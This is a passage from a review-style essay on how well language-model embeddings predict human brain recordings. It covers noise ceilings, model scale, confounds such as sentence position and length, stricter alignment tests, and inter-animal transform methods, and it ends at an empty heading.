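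Antonello and colleagues also compared their best models with a within-person ceiling, based on the story they had played ten times. The models' performance was approaching that ceiling in the precuneus and higher auditory areas, but not everywhere. This result is better evidence that models are close to the ceiling than any between-person comparison, because it does not depend on how well different brains line up. However, the listeners' familiarity with the story may have lowered the ceiling.

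*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) reports the same logarithmic trend for 28 models from eight families, with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. The smallest models predicted both hemispheres equally well, but as model size increased, predictions for the left hemisphere became increasingly better than those for the right. If larger models scored higher only because they give a regression more inputs, both hemispheres should benefit about equally. The growing asymmetry suggests that at least part of the gain is related to language.

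Size also seems to matter more than instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this training to eye movements and fMRI recordings from people reading. Making the models larger brought them closer to the human data than instruction tuning did.

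*Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters on ECoG recordings from 160 electrodes in eight of the podcast listeners. A revised version of August 2026 again reports a logarithmic gain, but it levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and a model with 66 billion did worse. One reviewer, whose comments accompany the paper, thought the curve looked more like a decline after 13 billion parameters than a plateau.

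Four of the models came from one family and were trained on the same text, so differences in training data cannot explain the gain among them. The three larger models (1.3 to 20 billion parameters) did significantly better than the smallest (125 million) at about a third of the electrodes. In one part of the inferior frontal gyrus and at the tip of the temporal lobe, performance did not improve beyond 1.3 billion parameters.

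The researchers took each electrode's highest correlation over all lags and layers. This slightly favours large models because they have more layers, and the highest of 80 noisy values tends to be higher than the highest of six. The plateau is more convincing as a result, since the largest models did not improve despite this advantage.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the podcast is too short to reveal what the largest models have learned. These models kept getting better at predicting its next word, but their brain scores stayed flat. If the improvement lies in rare constructions, the podcast's 5,000 words may contain too few of them to affect a correlation. Consistent with this, scores rose when the team fitted the regressions to more of the podcast, and Antonello and colleagues found the same with more hours of fMRI.

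Other recent comparisons also find little gain beyond a few billion parameters. Cui and colleagues saw no systematic improvement between models of about 7 billion and 13 to 14 billion parameters in their recordings of brain responses to *The Little Prince*. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters are sufficient for predicting fMRI responses to stories. The largest model that Hong and colleagues tested, a version of Llama 2, dates from 2023, so the plateau they found does not show how the most capable models of 2026 would score.

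### The number of features

Larger models usually have longer embeddings. Those in the ECoG study ranged from fewer than 800 numbers to 8,192, and each additional number gives the regression another variable with which to fit the brain responses. Hong and colleagues used PCA to reduce all embeddings to the same length. The logarithmic trend remained, although every score fell, and the reviewer noted that the scores of larger models seemed to fall further.

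Other controls have removed the advantage of larger models altogether. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions. After this correction, larger models did no better, and the contribution of training may have shrunk as models got larger.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, controlled the number of features by adapting the localizer task used in the scanner. They gave each model sentences and strings of nonwords, then kept a fixed number of units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Among eight Pythia models, all trained on the same text, the average brain score declined between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

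Each of these controls can distort the comparison. PCA may discard directions that predict brain activity. Using a fixed number of units samples a smaller fraction of a large model, so it may miss information that the model spreads over many units. However, when AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the analysis with more units, the ranking of the models barely changed. Larger models thus contain somewhat more information that a regression can use to predict brain activity, but it is doubtful whether they represent language in a more brain-like way.

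### Models that outgrow the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the Pythia models at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens of text. Up to about 128 million tokens, the models predicted brain activity no better than they had before training. Their scores then rose steeply until about 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the rest, more than 95 per cent of training. Models of very different sizes followed almost the same curve.

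During the same early period, the models learned the rules of grammar, which the team measured with tests such as choosing the well-formed sentence from a pair. World knowledge and commonsense reasoning came later and kept improving after the brain scores had levelled off. Across training, brain scores followed scores on the grammar tests significantly more closely than scores on the tests of knowledge and reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as a sign that the language network mainly represents the structure of language, and that models go beyond it as they acquire abilities that people use other parts of the brain for.

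This would also explain why the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues found across their 43 models, fades in better models. In the Pythia models, it held only up to about 2 billion training tokens. Caucheteux and King had earlier found a hint of this in networks they trained to predict the next word. The most accurate networks were right 46 per cent of the time, but MEG brain scores were highest in networks with 43 per cent accuracy, and fMRI brain scores were highest in networks with 32 per cent accuracy.

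The curve could also be level because the recordings are too limited to show further improvement. The team repeated the analysis with SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, at 16 points between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, long after its grammar scores had settled. Its normalised score still varied between 0.55 and 0.87 on the 52 ECoG sentences and between 0.06 and 0.26 on the five-minute stories, with no clear trend in either. A gradual gain of 15 per cent would be hard to detect in these two datasets with fluctuations this large.

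### New ceilings for old recordings

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a stricter test than the 2021 study by holding out whole topics or stories, so that the regression could not learn from neighbouring sentences in the same passage. This halved the raw scores of trained models on the reading passages. They also estimated new between-person ceilings using the 2021 method. The ceiling for the passages fell from 0.32 to 0.086 in one experiment and 0.144 in the other, perhaps because other people's recordings also predict unfamiliar topics less well. The ceiling rose from 0.17 to 0.222 for the ECoG sentences and fell from 0.20 to 0.178 for the stories.

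By the end of its training, SmolLM2 had reached 105 per cent of the new ceilings for the passages. This is about the same percentage as GPT-2 XL reached in 2021, but SmolLM2's raw correlation was less than half as large. On the ECoG sentences, SmolLM2 reached only 82 per cent of the ceiling, although its raw correlation of about 0.18 was practically the same as GPT-2 XL's. Comparing percentages between the two studies is therefore misleading unless the ceilings are also taken into account.

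SmolLM2 scored much lower on stories, reaching 13 per cent for those of 2021 and 5 per cent for two from the Narratives collection, again with five listeners. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that models do poorly on stories because they mostly capture local coherence and miss connections across longer stretches of text. But other listeners also have advantages over a model that reads a transcript, such as hearing the speaker's voice, and both datasets give the regression little to learn from. Antonello and colleagues came close to the ceiling in some brain areas with stories too, so the use of stories cannot fully explain the low scores.

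SmolLM2 reached an average of 54 per cent of the ceiling across the five datasets. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are not saturated, meaning that better models could still score higher. That conclusion is safe for four of the datasets, where the model scored below the estimated ceiling even though the estimate is probably too low. For the passages, where the model scored above the ceiling, only a better estimate could show how much higher models can still score.

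Newer models don't always score higher than GPT-2 XL. On the 1,000 six-word sentences, SmolLM2 reached about 0.35, slightly below the 0.38 of the older and larger GPT-2 XL, although the two studies fitted their regressions differently. Raw correlation does rise with model size, up to a few billion parameters, but most of these gains were reported without a ceiling for comparison.

In the table below, the scores and ceilings are correlations, and the ratio is the score divided by the ceiling. "About" marks scores calculated from a published ratio. Where the ceiling is a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend an interval from the score to the ratio, with the ratio capped at 1.

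| Study and model | Recordings | Type of ceiling | Ceiling | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Passages, fMRI | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.32 | about 0.32 | about 1.00 |
| Same | Sentences, ECoG | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.17 | about 0.17 | about 1.00 |
| Same | Stories, fMRI | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.20 | about 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Caucheteux and King, 12-layer model | Sentences, fMRI | Between-person | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.80 |
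| Same | Sentences, MEG | Between-person | 0.020 | 0.041 | 2.05 |
| Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Sentences, fMRI, average of five people | Between-person, for the average | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Podcast, ECoG | Between-person, seven others | 0.284 | 0.188 | 0.66 |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, SmolLM2 | Passages, fMRI | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.086 and 0.144 | about 0.1 | 1.05 |
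| Same | Sentences, ECoG | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.222 | about 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Same | Sentences, fMRI, average of five people | Between-person, for the average | 0.559 | about 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Same | Stories of 2021, fMRI | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.178 | about 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Same | Narratives stories, fMRI | Between-person, extrapolated | 0.181 | about 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Antonello and colleagues, largest models | Stories, fMRI | Within-person, ten repeats | varies by voxel | varies by voxel | near 1 in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex |

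## What else can explain a high score

A score near the noise ceiling shows that a model predicts most of what is predictable in a recording, but not which of the model's features are responsible. Suppose that people read passages one sentence at a time, and activity in a voxel rises with the number of words in the sentence. All the readers will share this response. Any features that contain sentence length will predict it, whether or not they come from a system that processes language. Averaging over people or projecting their recordings into a shared space does not remove this response, because both methods keep whatever people have in common.

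Much of the evidence on this problem comes from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, which reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used in 2021. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on the reading passages and GPT-2 XL. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models. Idan Blank co-authored the 2021 study and both reanalyses.

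### Test sentences from familiar passages

Schrimpf and colleagues split sentences between the training and test data at random, so the regression could be trained on three sentences of a passage about a clarinet and tested on the fourth. Brain responses to neighbouring sentences are similar, partly because the sentences share a topic and partly because fMRI signals drift slowly whatever a person is reading.

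Suppose that a fifth of the variance in a voxel is the same for all four sentences of a passage and the rest is unrelated. Predicting the response to one sentence from the average response to the other three gives a correlation of

0.20 ÷ √(0.20 + 0.80/3) = 0.29

This is close to the ceiling of 0.32 that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated for the passages, and the calculation uses no information about the words.

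To measure the effect in real data, the Los Angeles group built a baseline that contains no words either. It gives each sentence its own feature, then blurs these features within each passage, so that sentences have similar features if they come from the same passage and nothing in common otherwise. With random splits, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets.

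The group also calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL the baseline accounts for:

share accounted for = 1 − (*R*² of both together − *R*² of the baseline) ÷ *R*² of the model

If the baseline and the model each explain 3 per cent of the variance and together explain 3.6 per cent, the share is 1 − 0.6/3, or 80 per cent. In the 2026 analysis, the share was over 80 per cent for the passages, over 50 per cent for the ECoG sentences and nearly 100 per cent for the stories.

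A large share does not show that the overlap is an artefact. In the example, the model and the baseline each account for 80 per cent of what the other explains. Sentences from one passage are about the same topic, so some of what the baseline predicts is probably a response to that topic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that random splits make it impossible to separate such a response from slow drift.

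Holding out whole passages, sentences or stories fixes this problem. The baseline's score then falls to zero by construction. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but it stayed significantly above zero. For the passages, the best layers changed from the first and last to the middle when the group held out whole passages instead of splitting the data at random.

Several conclusions from 2021 no longer held after this change. Among models that take context into account, better next-word predictors no longer had significantly higher brain scores. Models that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer consistently outscored models that also use the words that follow. The agreement between datasets on which models are best also largely disappeared. With GloVe and another static model left out, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant. The static models still scored below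 all the contextual ones.

These failures concern three small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found random splits in only one. Caucheteux and King, for example, kept neighbouring material together. In their recordings of about 100 people, brain scores did rise with the models' accuracy at predicting words, up to a point. In *Open reviews*, Samuel Nastase, a co-author of several studies that avoid the problem, accepted the correction but warned against treating it as a verdict on the whole field. The published paper has a milder title than the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and notes that many studies avoid these pitfalls.

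### Position, length and single words

Holding out whole passages does not remove responses to features that recur in every passage. Each passage has a first sentence, and all of them contain longer and shorter ones. Feghhi and colleagues therefore started with the position and length of each sentence and added more complex features step by step. They did this separately for the two experiments that make up the passages dataset. The table gives the share of variance that each set of features explained in held-out passages:

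| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| Plus separate embeddings for different senses of a word | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| Plus sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| Plus GPT-2 XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the smaller experiment, position, length and static word embeddings predicted more than GPT-2 XL did. Once all the simpler features were in the regression, GPT-2 XL added 0.5 percentage points in one experiment and 0.2 in the other.

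Position and length alone accounted for 39 and 61 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. Adding static word embeddings raised the figures to 81 and 90 per cent. We learn little from sentence length about how people understand language, but anyone who understands a text must respond to what its words mean, so the higher figures don't measure the size of an artefact. The results suggest that most of GPT-2 XL's success with these passages comes from position, length and the meanings of single words, and little from how it combines words in context.

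In the ECoG dataset, where every sentence had eight words, the position of a word within its sentence accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained. At many electrodes, activity rises from the first word to the last, and the researchers who made the recordings took this as a sign that people build up the meaning of the sentence as they read. But word position would predict this rise well whether it reflects comprehension or merely the passing of time, which makes the result hard to interpret.

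For the stories, position and word rate accounted for nearly everything GPT-2 XL predicted, which was mainly a change in brain activity at the beginning of each story. Antonello and colleagues had found a similar change in the first 100 seconds of their recordings and excluded that period from their tests. Even GPT-2 XL's low score on these stories in 2021 may therefore overstate how much of what people heard it captured.

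The comparison favours simple features in one respect, because they have fewer weights to estimate from limited data. Position and length take five numbers per sentence and a GPT-2 XL embedding takes 1,600, but the larger experiment has only 384 sentences. Ridge regression limits the resulting errors but also prevents the fit from using all the information in the embedding. Both reanalyses acknowledge that more data per person could widen the gap between GPT-2 XL and the simple features.

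Nastase raises another possibility, that the choice of voxels favoured the simple features. A voxel that responds equally strongly to every sentence passes the localizer task, but an encoding model needs voxels whose activity varies with the content of the sentences. Nastase also points out that many fMRI studies already include word rate and speech sounds in the regression. Zada and colleagues did so in their study of conversations and still found that GPT-2's embeddings predicted activity. Fewer studies control for position.

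### Untrained models

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained models, whose weights are still random, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the design of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, might itself be brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that untrained GPT-2 XL's predictions reflect the position and length of sentences. GPT-2 adds a set of numbers to each token that depends on its position, so sentences in the same position have similar embeddings even when these numbers are random. The first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so adding up the outputs over all the tokens in a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences. Position and length accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of what untrained GPT-2 XL predicted in the two passage experiments.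 In all three datasets, adding the untrained model to position and word rate did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

An untrained model's score also depends on how its starting weights are set. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of starting weights for GPT-2. With the defaults from a widely used software library, the untrained model predicted brain responses to the passages well above chance. Its score was indistinguishable from zero when all the weights came from one normal distribution. Both versions had the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot produce a high score.

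That study mainly tested whether a model needs far more text than a child hears. The team trained versions of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Children hear roughly 100 million words in their first ten years, according to one of the higher estimates. The model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity about as well as a fully trained GPT-2, while those trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse.

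The comparison with children is only approximate, because the model was trained on Wikipedia and books and went through this text more than ten times, for a total of 1.87 billion tokens. By contrast, the Pythia models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested were trained mostly on new text, and after a similar number of words they were still no better than untrained models.

The test was also weak. Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used random splits, and with such splits their wordless baseline did as well as a fully trained model. Training could have raised the score just by teaching GPT-2 to give similar embeddings to sentences on the same topic. So although a model can reach a high score on this benchmark after training on a realistic amount of text, we cannot conclude that it has learned language as a child does.

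### Two stricter tests from 2026

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes that a model should pass four tests before anyone describes it as aligned with the brain:

- **Prediction.** The model's features must predict held-out activity better than basic features such as timing, and better than the best of eight controls. These include random numbers, the model's own embeddings shifted in time, and embeddings of text in the wrong order.
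- **Pattern.** The model's scores across electrodes or sensors must follow a pattern like the one found when comparing brain recordings with each other.
- **Removal.** Removing a particular property from the embeddings must lower the scores selectively.
- **Reliability.** The match must be large relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

The procedure, called L-PACT, counts each pass as 1 and each failure as 0 and multiplies the results, so a high score on one test cannot make up for failing another. Jia applied it to the podcast, to recordings from inside the brains of people watching films, and to MEG recordings of people listening to stories. The final table has 146 rows, each combining the evidence for one set of conditions, and none of them passed.

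The design makes passing hard even for a good model, because the model has to beat the highest-scoring control rather than a typical one. If eight useless controls had scores that varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would score about 0.03 on average. One control also uses embeddings from a different layer of the same model. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a model can represent language well and still fail to beat this control. Jia reports, however, that leaving out any one type of control did not produce a pass.

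A more serious problem is that, even before the controls were added, only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings. Most of Jia's encoding models therefore failed to predict anything, although other groups have predicted the podcast recordings well above chance with similar models. We cannot learn from these failures whether successful predictions reflect language or something simpler.

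Jia also checked whether one brain recording could pass as a model of another. Comparisons between separate recording sessions in the film dataset passed the pattern test on all nine summary measures, while comparisons between different podcast listeners passed on none. The podcast result is unsurprising because surgeons had put the electrodes in different places, but it means that a language model's failure on the same test is weak evidence that it differs from the brain. Jia did not run the prediction or removal tests on brain recordings. Only a simulation with an artificial signal passed all four tests, which shows that the procedure can detect a match but not that it would detect a realistic one.

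A month later, Jia published *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, which uses the same three sources and eight fairly small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. It reports prediction separately from the stronger claims. In the film and podcast datasets, 67 of 432 rows (16 per cent) met the criterion for prediction beyond the controls. In the earlier analysis, none of the 36 comparisons for these datasets passed.

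If a model's embeddings were interchangeable with the basic features and eight types of control, they would score highest in about a tenth of the rows, or 43. By this rough calculation, the 67 rows where they did score highest are only modestly more than chance would produce. The rows are far from independent, because they combine different models, layers and measures for the same 18 or so people. Some controls contain real information about the text, so the other 365 rows do not show that the models lack that information. Both studies are useful mainly for separating claims that researchers often treat as the same, and neither gives a reliable estimate of how often models match brains.

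### Evidence that the match involves language

Training a model on something other than language is a more direct test of whether language matters. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with three models trained on protein sequences. The protein models were similar in architecture to some of the language models and, like them, had learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence. Parra used fMRI recordings of six people reading the 243 sentences from the smaller passage experiment. The language models predicted this activity, but the protein models did not.

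The result makes it unlikely that just any large network trained to fill gaps would score highly. It is weaker evidence about which aspect of language is responsible, because a model trained only on proteins presumably cannot distinguish one English word from another, so even GloVe should score higher.

Parra also removed the numbers that encode each token's position, which lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra treats this as evidence that the match between models and brains depends on sentence structure. But we would expect the same drop if the models had been predicting responses to position itself, as the Los Angeles group suspects.

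*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. This decline would be surprising if brain scores depended only on sentence length and position, but expected if they depend on word meanings, because a model that loses information about what words mean will do worse on many tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features that predict brain activity are useful for language, but it does not show that brains and models use them in the same way.

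### Word meanings and sentence structure

If word meanings account for most of the match, context should add little, and the match should not depend on how well a model predicts the next word. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, using the brain recordings of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They compared static embeddings with contextual ones from several versions of BERT.

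The contextual embeddings predicted activity in all three languages, in similar areas and about equally well from layer to layer. They explained some variance that static embeddings did not, but they did not consistently score higher. The team then calculated surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, at every layer. If prediction explained the match, brain scores should have changed across layers along with surprisal, but they did not. Nor did they change along with a measure of how much each layer compresses its information.

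These findings do not support the idea that prediction causes the match, but they are only weak evidence against it. Yang and colleagues averaged activity within 416 large regions, which blurs fine patterns that might distinguish one layer from another. When scores barely change across layers, there is also little variation for surprisal to explain. The team points out that the brain could predict upcoming words even if prediction is not what makes a model's embeddings resemble brain activity.

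Ordinary stories make it hard to separate words from structure because the two change together. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote sentences designed to separate them. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences each, using a scanner with a stronger magnet than most fMRI studies use. For each pair of sentences, they measured how much the brain's responses differed, and they compared these differences with the distances between the same sentences in eight transformers and eleven other models.

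A model that ignores word order represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identically, while one that encodes who did what to whom represents them very differently. The transformers matched the brain better than models that ignore word order. But *When word order matters*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the transformers all performed poorly, and significantly worse than models that explicitly encode the relations between words. One referee praised the team for registering its analysis in advance, which makes it less likely that it got this result by choosing a favourable method afterwards.

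Comparing distances gives equal weight to every number in an embedding. If only a few numbers represent who did what to whom, the others may obscure them, whereas a regression could give those few more weight. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, looked for this information in four language models. The overall similarity of two sentences did not reflect whether the same character was acting in both. The team also found little sign of the information in any part of the embeddings, but it was clearly present in some attention heads, the components that determine how much each word influences the representation of another.

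Language models can therefore identify who did what to whom, but this information has little effect on the embeddings that researchers usually compare with brains. Highly controlled sentences make the problem look larger than it is in everyday language, because in most stories the words alone make it fairly clear who is doing what. For the same reason, a model can score well on stories without representing sentence structure as people do.

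### From prediction to computation

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that brains and language models share common principles. They say that both represent language as patterns of activity over many units, with no separate systems for grammar and meaning, and that both learn these patterns from how people use words in context. In their view, such models explain language better than theories in which the mind applies rules to symbols, because no rule-based system has handled ordinary language so well.

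Nastase and colleagues argue only that the brain and language models use a similar format, "a distributed, high-dimensional population code". They do not claim that a brain score alone establishes this, or that it shows that the two have a similar architecture or algorithm, and they list differences in wiring, learning and training material.

The opposing argument is that very different mechanisms would produce the same scores. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts language with vision. Neuroscientists already knew the order in which visual areas process an image, so they could check whether the layers of a network followed it. They know much less about the stages of language processing and have no agreed standard for a successful match. Without one, the paper argues, nobody can tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

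The reanalyses of the 2021 data support this argument. Models that read in one direction, models that read in both and networks that process words one at a time all predicted brain responses to the passages about equally well. Position, length and GloVe came close, although GloVe does not process sentences. If systems that work so differently get similar scores, we cannot tell from the scores which of them works like the brain.

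Brain scores also probably cannot test the claim about format. Brain activity is spread over many neurons whichever theory of language is right, and a regression can find information in that activity even if the brain also uses rules. The claim has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as how well language models handle language without built-in grammar. Both sides can agree that experiments separating competing models would help, since Nastase and colleagues also call for them. The word-order study is one such experiment, and its result favours models with explicit structure, although a network could in principle learn to represent that structure too.

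The question also matters to some AI safety researchers. If an AI system organised its concepts as people do, researchers might find it easier to identify what the system represents and to check whether its concept of "harm", for example, matches ours. *do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the evidence for this premise, including how well networks predict brain activity. The results above weaken the evidence from brain prediction. A high score may come largely from position, length and the meanings of single words, and only word meanings would help to identify concepts. Knowing that a model represents "harm" roughly as people do would not show whether it represents who is harming whom, and embeddings and brains seem to differ most in how they represent this. Denning and colleagues found information about who does what to whom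 by examining the attention heads directly, without brain recordings.

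## Comparing a model with a brain as one brain is compared with another

Very different systems get similar brain scores partly because an encoding model can combine a system's features in any proportions. Researchers could restrict this freedom by comparing models with brains using only the kinds of maps that relate one brain to another. Suppose that reordering the voxels were enough to turn one listener's responses into another's. A model that matched a listener only after a regression had mixed a thousand of its features would then not be responding the way another listener does.

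*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021. The paper defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that predicts one individual's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. A set of maps is stricter than any larger set that contains it. Reorderings, for example, are stricter than weighted sums, because every reordering is a weighted sum in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Accuracy takes priority over strictness in choosing the set. Even the best set may not predict perfectly, because one brain can respond to differences that another does not respond to.

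### Predicting in both directions

Either person's brain responses can be used to predict the other's, so the proposal also requires researchers to predict the model from the brain. Suppose a brain has two voxels that contain the earlier dialogue and place signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a model has ten units. Two of the units contain these signals, and the other eight contain signals unrelated to them and to each other. A regression from the model to the brain can predict both voxels perfectly by giving the eight extra units a weight of zero. A regression from the brain to the model predicts two units perfectly but cannot predict the other eight at all.

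The table compares this model with two others, using the average *R*² over voxels or units:

| Signals in the model | Model predicts brain | Brain predicts model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *s*₁, *s*₂ and eight others | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *s*₁ only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The usual one-way test gives the first two models the same score, although the second contains signals that the brain lacks. Averaging the scores from both directions gives them different scores, but it also ranks a model that lacks half of the brain's signals above one that has them all. Reporting both directions is therefore more informative than reporting their average.

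Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found this kind of asymmetry in recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often had units that the neurons could not predict, whereas predictions between two monkeys were symmetric. They conclude that the networks represent things the monkeys' brains do not. The symmetry between monkeys is weaker support for this than it seems, because electrodes reach only a small sample of each monkey's neurons, so missing neurons would affect both directions alike, while researchers can read every unit in a network. The units the neurons did predict were also the ones relevant to behaviour, which is stronger evidence because gaps in the sampling would not obviously produce that difference.

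### A population of simulated brains

Thobani and colleagues first looked for the transform class in a population where they could record everything. They trained copies of AlexNet, an image-processing network, using different random starting weights and a different order of training images for each copy. They treated each copy as an animal. They then showed the copies 10,000 images, fitted maps between copies on 80 per cent of the images and tested the maps on the rest.

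Each layer of such a network takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function to every sum. The team used

softplus(*x*) = ln(1 + e^*x*)

which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. This resembles the way a neuron's firing rate depends on its input, and the team added noise like that of firing neurons.

Ridge regression predicted one copy's units from another's very well in every layer before the activation function was applied. Afterward, the predictions were only moderately good in the middle layers, but they were very good again at the next layer's weighted sums. The team calls this alternation zippering.

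An example shows why the activation function makes prediction difficult. Suppose that a unit in copy 2 receives the sum of the inputs to two units in copy 1. Those inputs are 2 and −2 for one image and both 0 for another, so the unit in copy 2 receives 0 and outputs 0.69 each time. The two units in copy 1 output 2.13 and 0.13 for the first image and 0.69 each for the second. Their outputs add up to 2.25 for the first image and 1.39 for the second, so the sum cannot predict the output of the unit in copy 2, which is the same for both images.

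The remedy is to undo the activation function in the first copy, apply a linear map and then apply the activation function again. This "Zippering Transform" predicted the other copy substantially better than ridge regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses, which could learn almost any map, was not substantially better than the Zippering Transform. The Zippering Transform is therefore nearly as accurate as possible in this population, and it is much stricter than the seven-layer network.

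### Telling areas apart

Strictness is hard to measure directly, so the team used a substitute. If a set of maps is no more flexible than it has to be, it should relate the same area in two individuals well and different areas badly. For each area in each individual, they calculated a silhouette score:

(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

Here *a* is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other individuals and *b* is the average dissimilarity to different areas. In the simulated networks, layers took the place of areas.

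Soft matching, the unit-matching method the team tried, pairs individual units in one population with individual units in another, and allows the populations to differ in size. It is a stricter map than ridge regression, but it scored lower both in predicting the same layer and in telling layers apart. It also gave neighbouring layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

This is because a method can only tell areas apart if it can also match the same area across listeners. As in the SRM example, weighted sums can perfectly relate a listener whose voxels contain *s*₁ and *s*₂ to one whose voxels contain the mixtures (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. But the absolute correlation between a single voxel in one listener and any voxel in the other is at most 0.71, so one explains no more than half of the other's variance. Unit matching would therefore give *a* = 0.5 for two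 areas that differ only in how their voxels mix the signals. If unrelated areas had a dissimilarity of *b* = 0.9, the silhouette score would be 0.44. Ridge regression might lower *b* to 0.7 because it is more flexible, but it would also lower *a* to 0, giving a score of 1.

A mapping can also be too flexible. The seven-layer network made different layers look more alike, so its silhouette score was lower than that of the Zippering Transform.

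### Thirty-one mice and a thousand pictures

The team repeated the comparison with recordings of neurons in six brain areas of 31 mice that had seen 118 visual stimuli 50 times each. To predict one mouse's responses, they pooled the neurons of the others. Nobody knows the exact activation function of a mouse's neurons, so the team used an approximate version of the Zippering Transform. Soft matching again predicted worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and the approximate Zippering Transform did better still. With only 118 stimuli for fitting and testing the maps, the order of the methods is more reliable than their absolute scores.

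The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 pictures in seven visual areas (V1, V2, V3, hV4 and one higher area in each of three processing streams). Ridge regression was the most accurate method on these data and the best at telling areas apart. Its scores followed the distance between areas in the visual hierarchy more closely than soft matching scores did. Regressions that force most weights to zero, which are between the two in strictness, were somewhat less accurate than ridge regression and somewhat worse at telling areas apart. The approximate Zippering Transform brought no noticeable gain, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the effect of the activation function to be detectable.

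These results make ridge regression the best available estimate for human visual cortex, but it may not be the right one. The true class of mappings could be broader, because a thousand pictures were too few to fit a very flexible network as a control. It could also be narrower, with a restriction that none of the methods included, such as allowing units to mix only within certain groups.

Mapping in both directions changed the assessment of topographic networks, which are trained with a penalty that encourages neighbouring units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond alike. Earlier work had found that these networks reproduce the layout of visual areas, but ridge regression from model to brain could not distinguish them from ordinary networks. Regression from brain to model clearly distinguished them, and favoured those with an intermediate penalty. Soft matching separated the models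 less because it gave them all low scores.

Thobani and colleagues take this as new evidence for topographic networks. The evidence would be stronger if they had ruled out a simpler explanation. When neighbouring units respond alike, a network has fewer distinct signals, which makes it easier to predict, as with the model above that contained only *s*₁. Noise in the voxels used as predictors also degrades the brain-to-model scores, and the team had no correction for it.

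In mice, strict methods separated the candidate models more when predicting mouse brain responses from models, and flexible methods separated them more when predicting in the other direction. Averaged over both directions, the methods did about equally well.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

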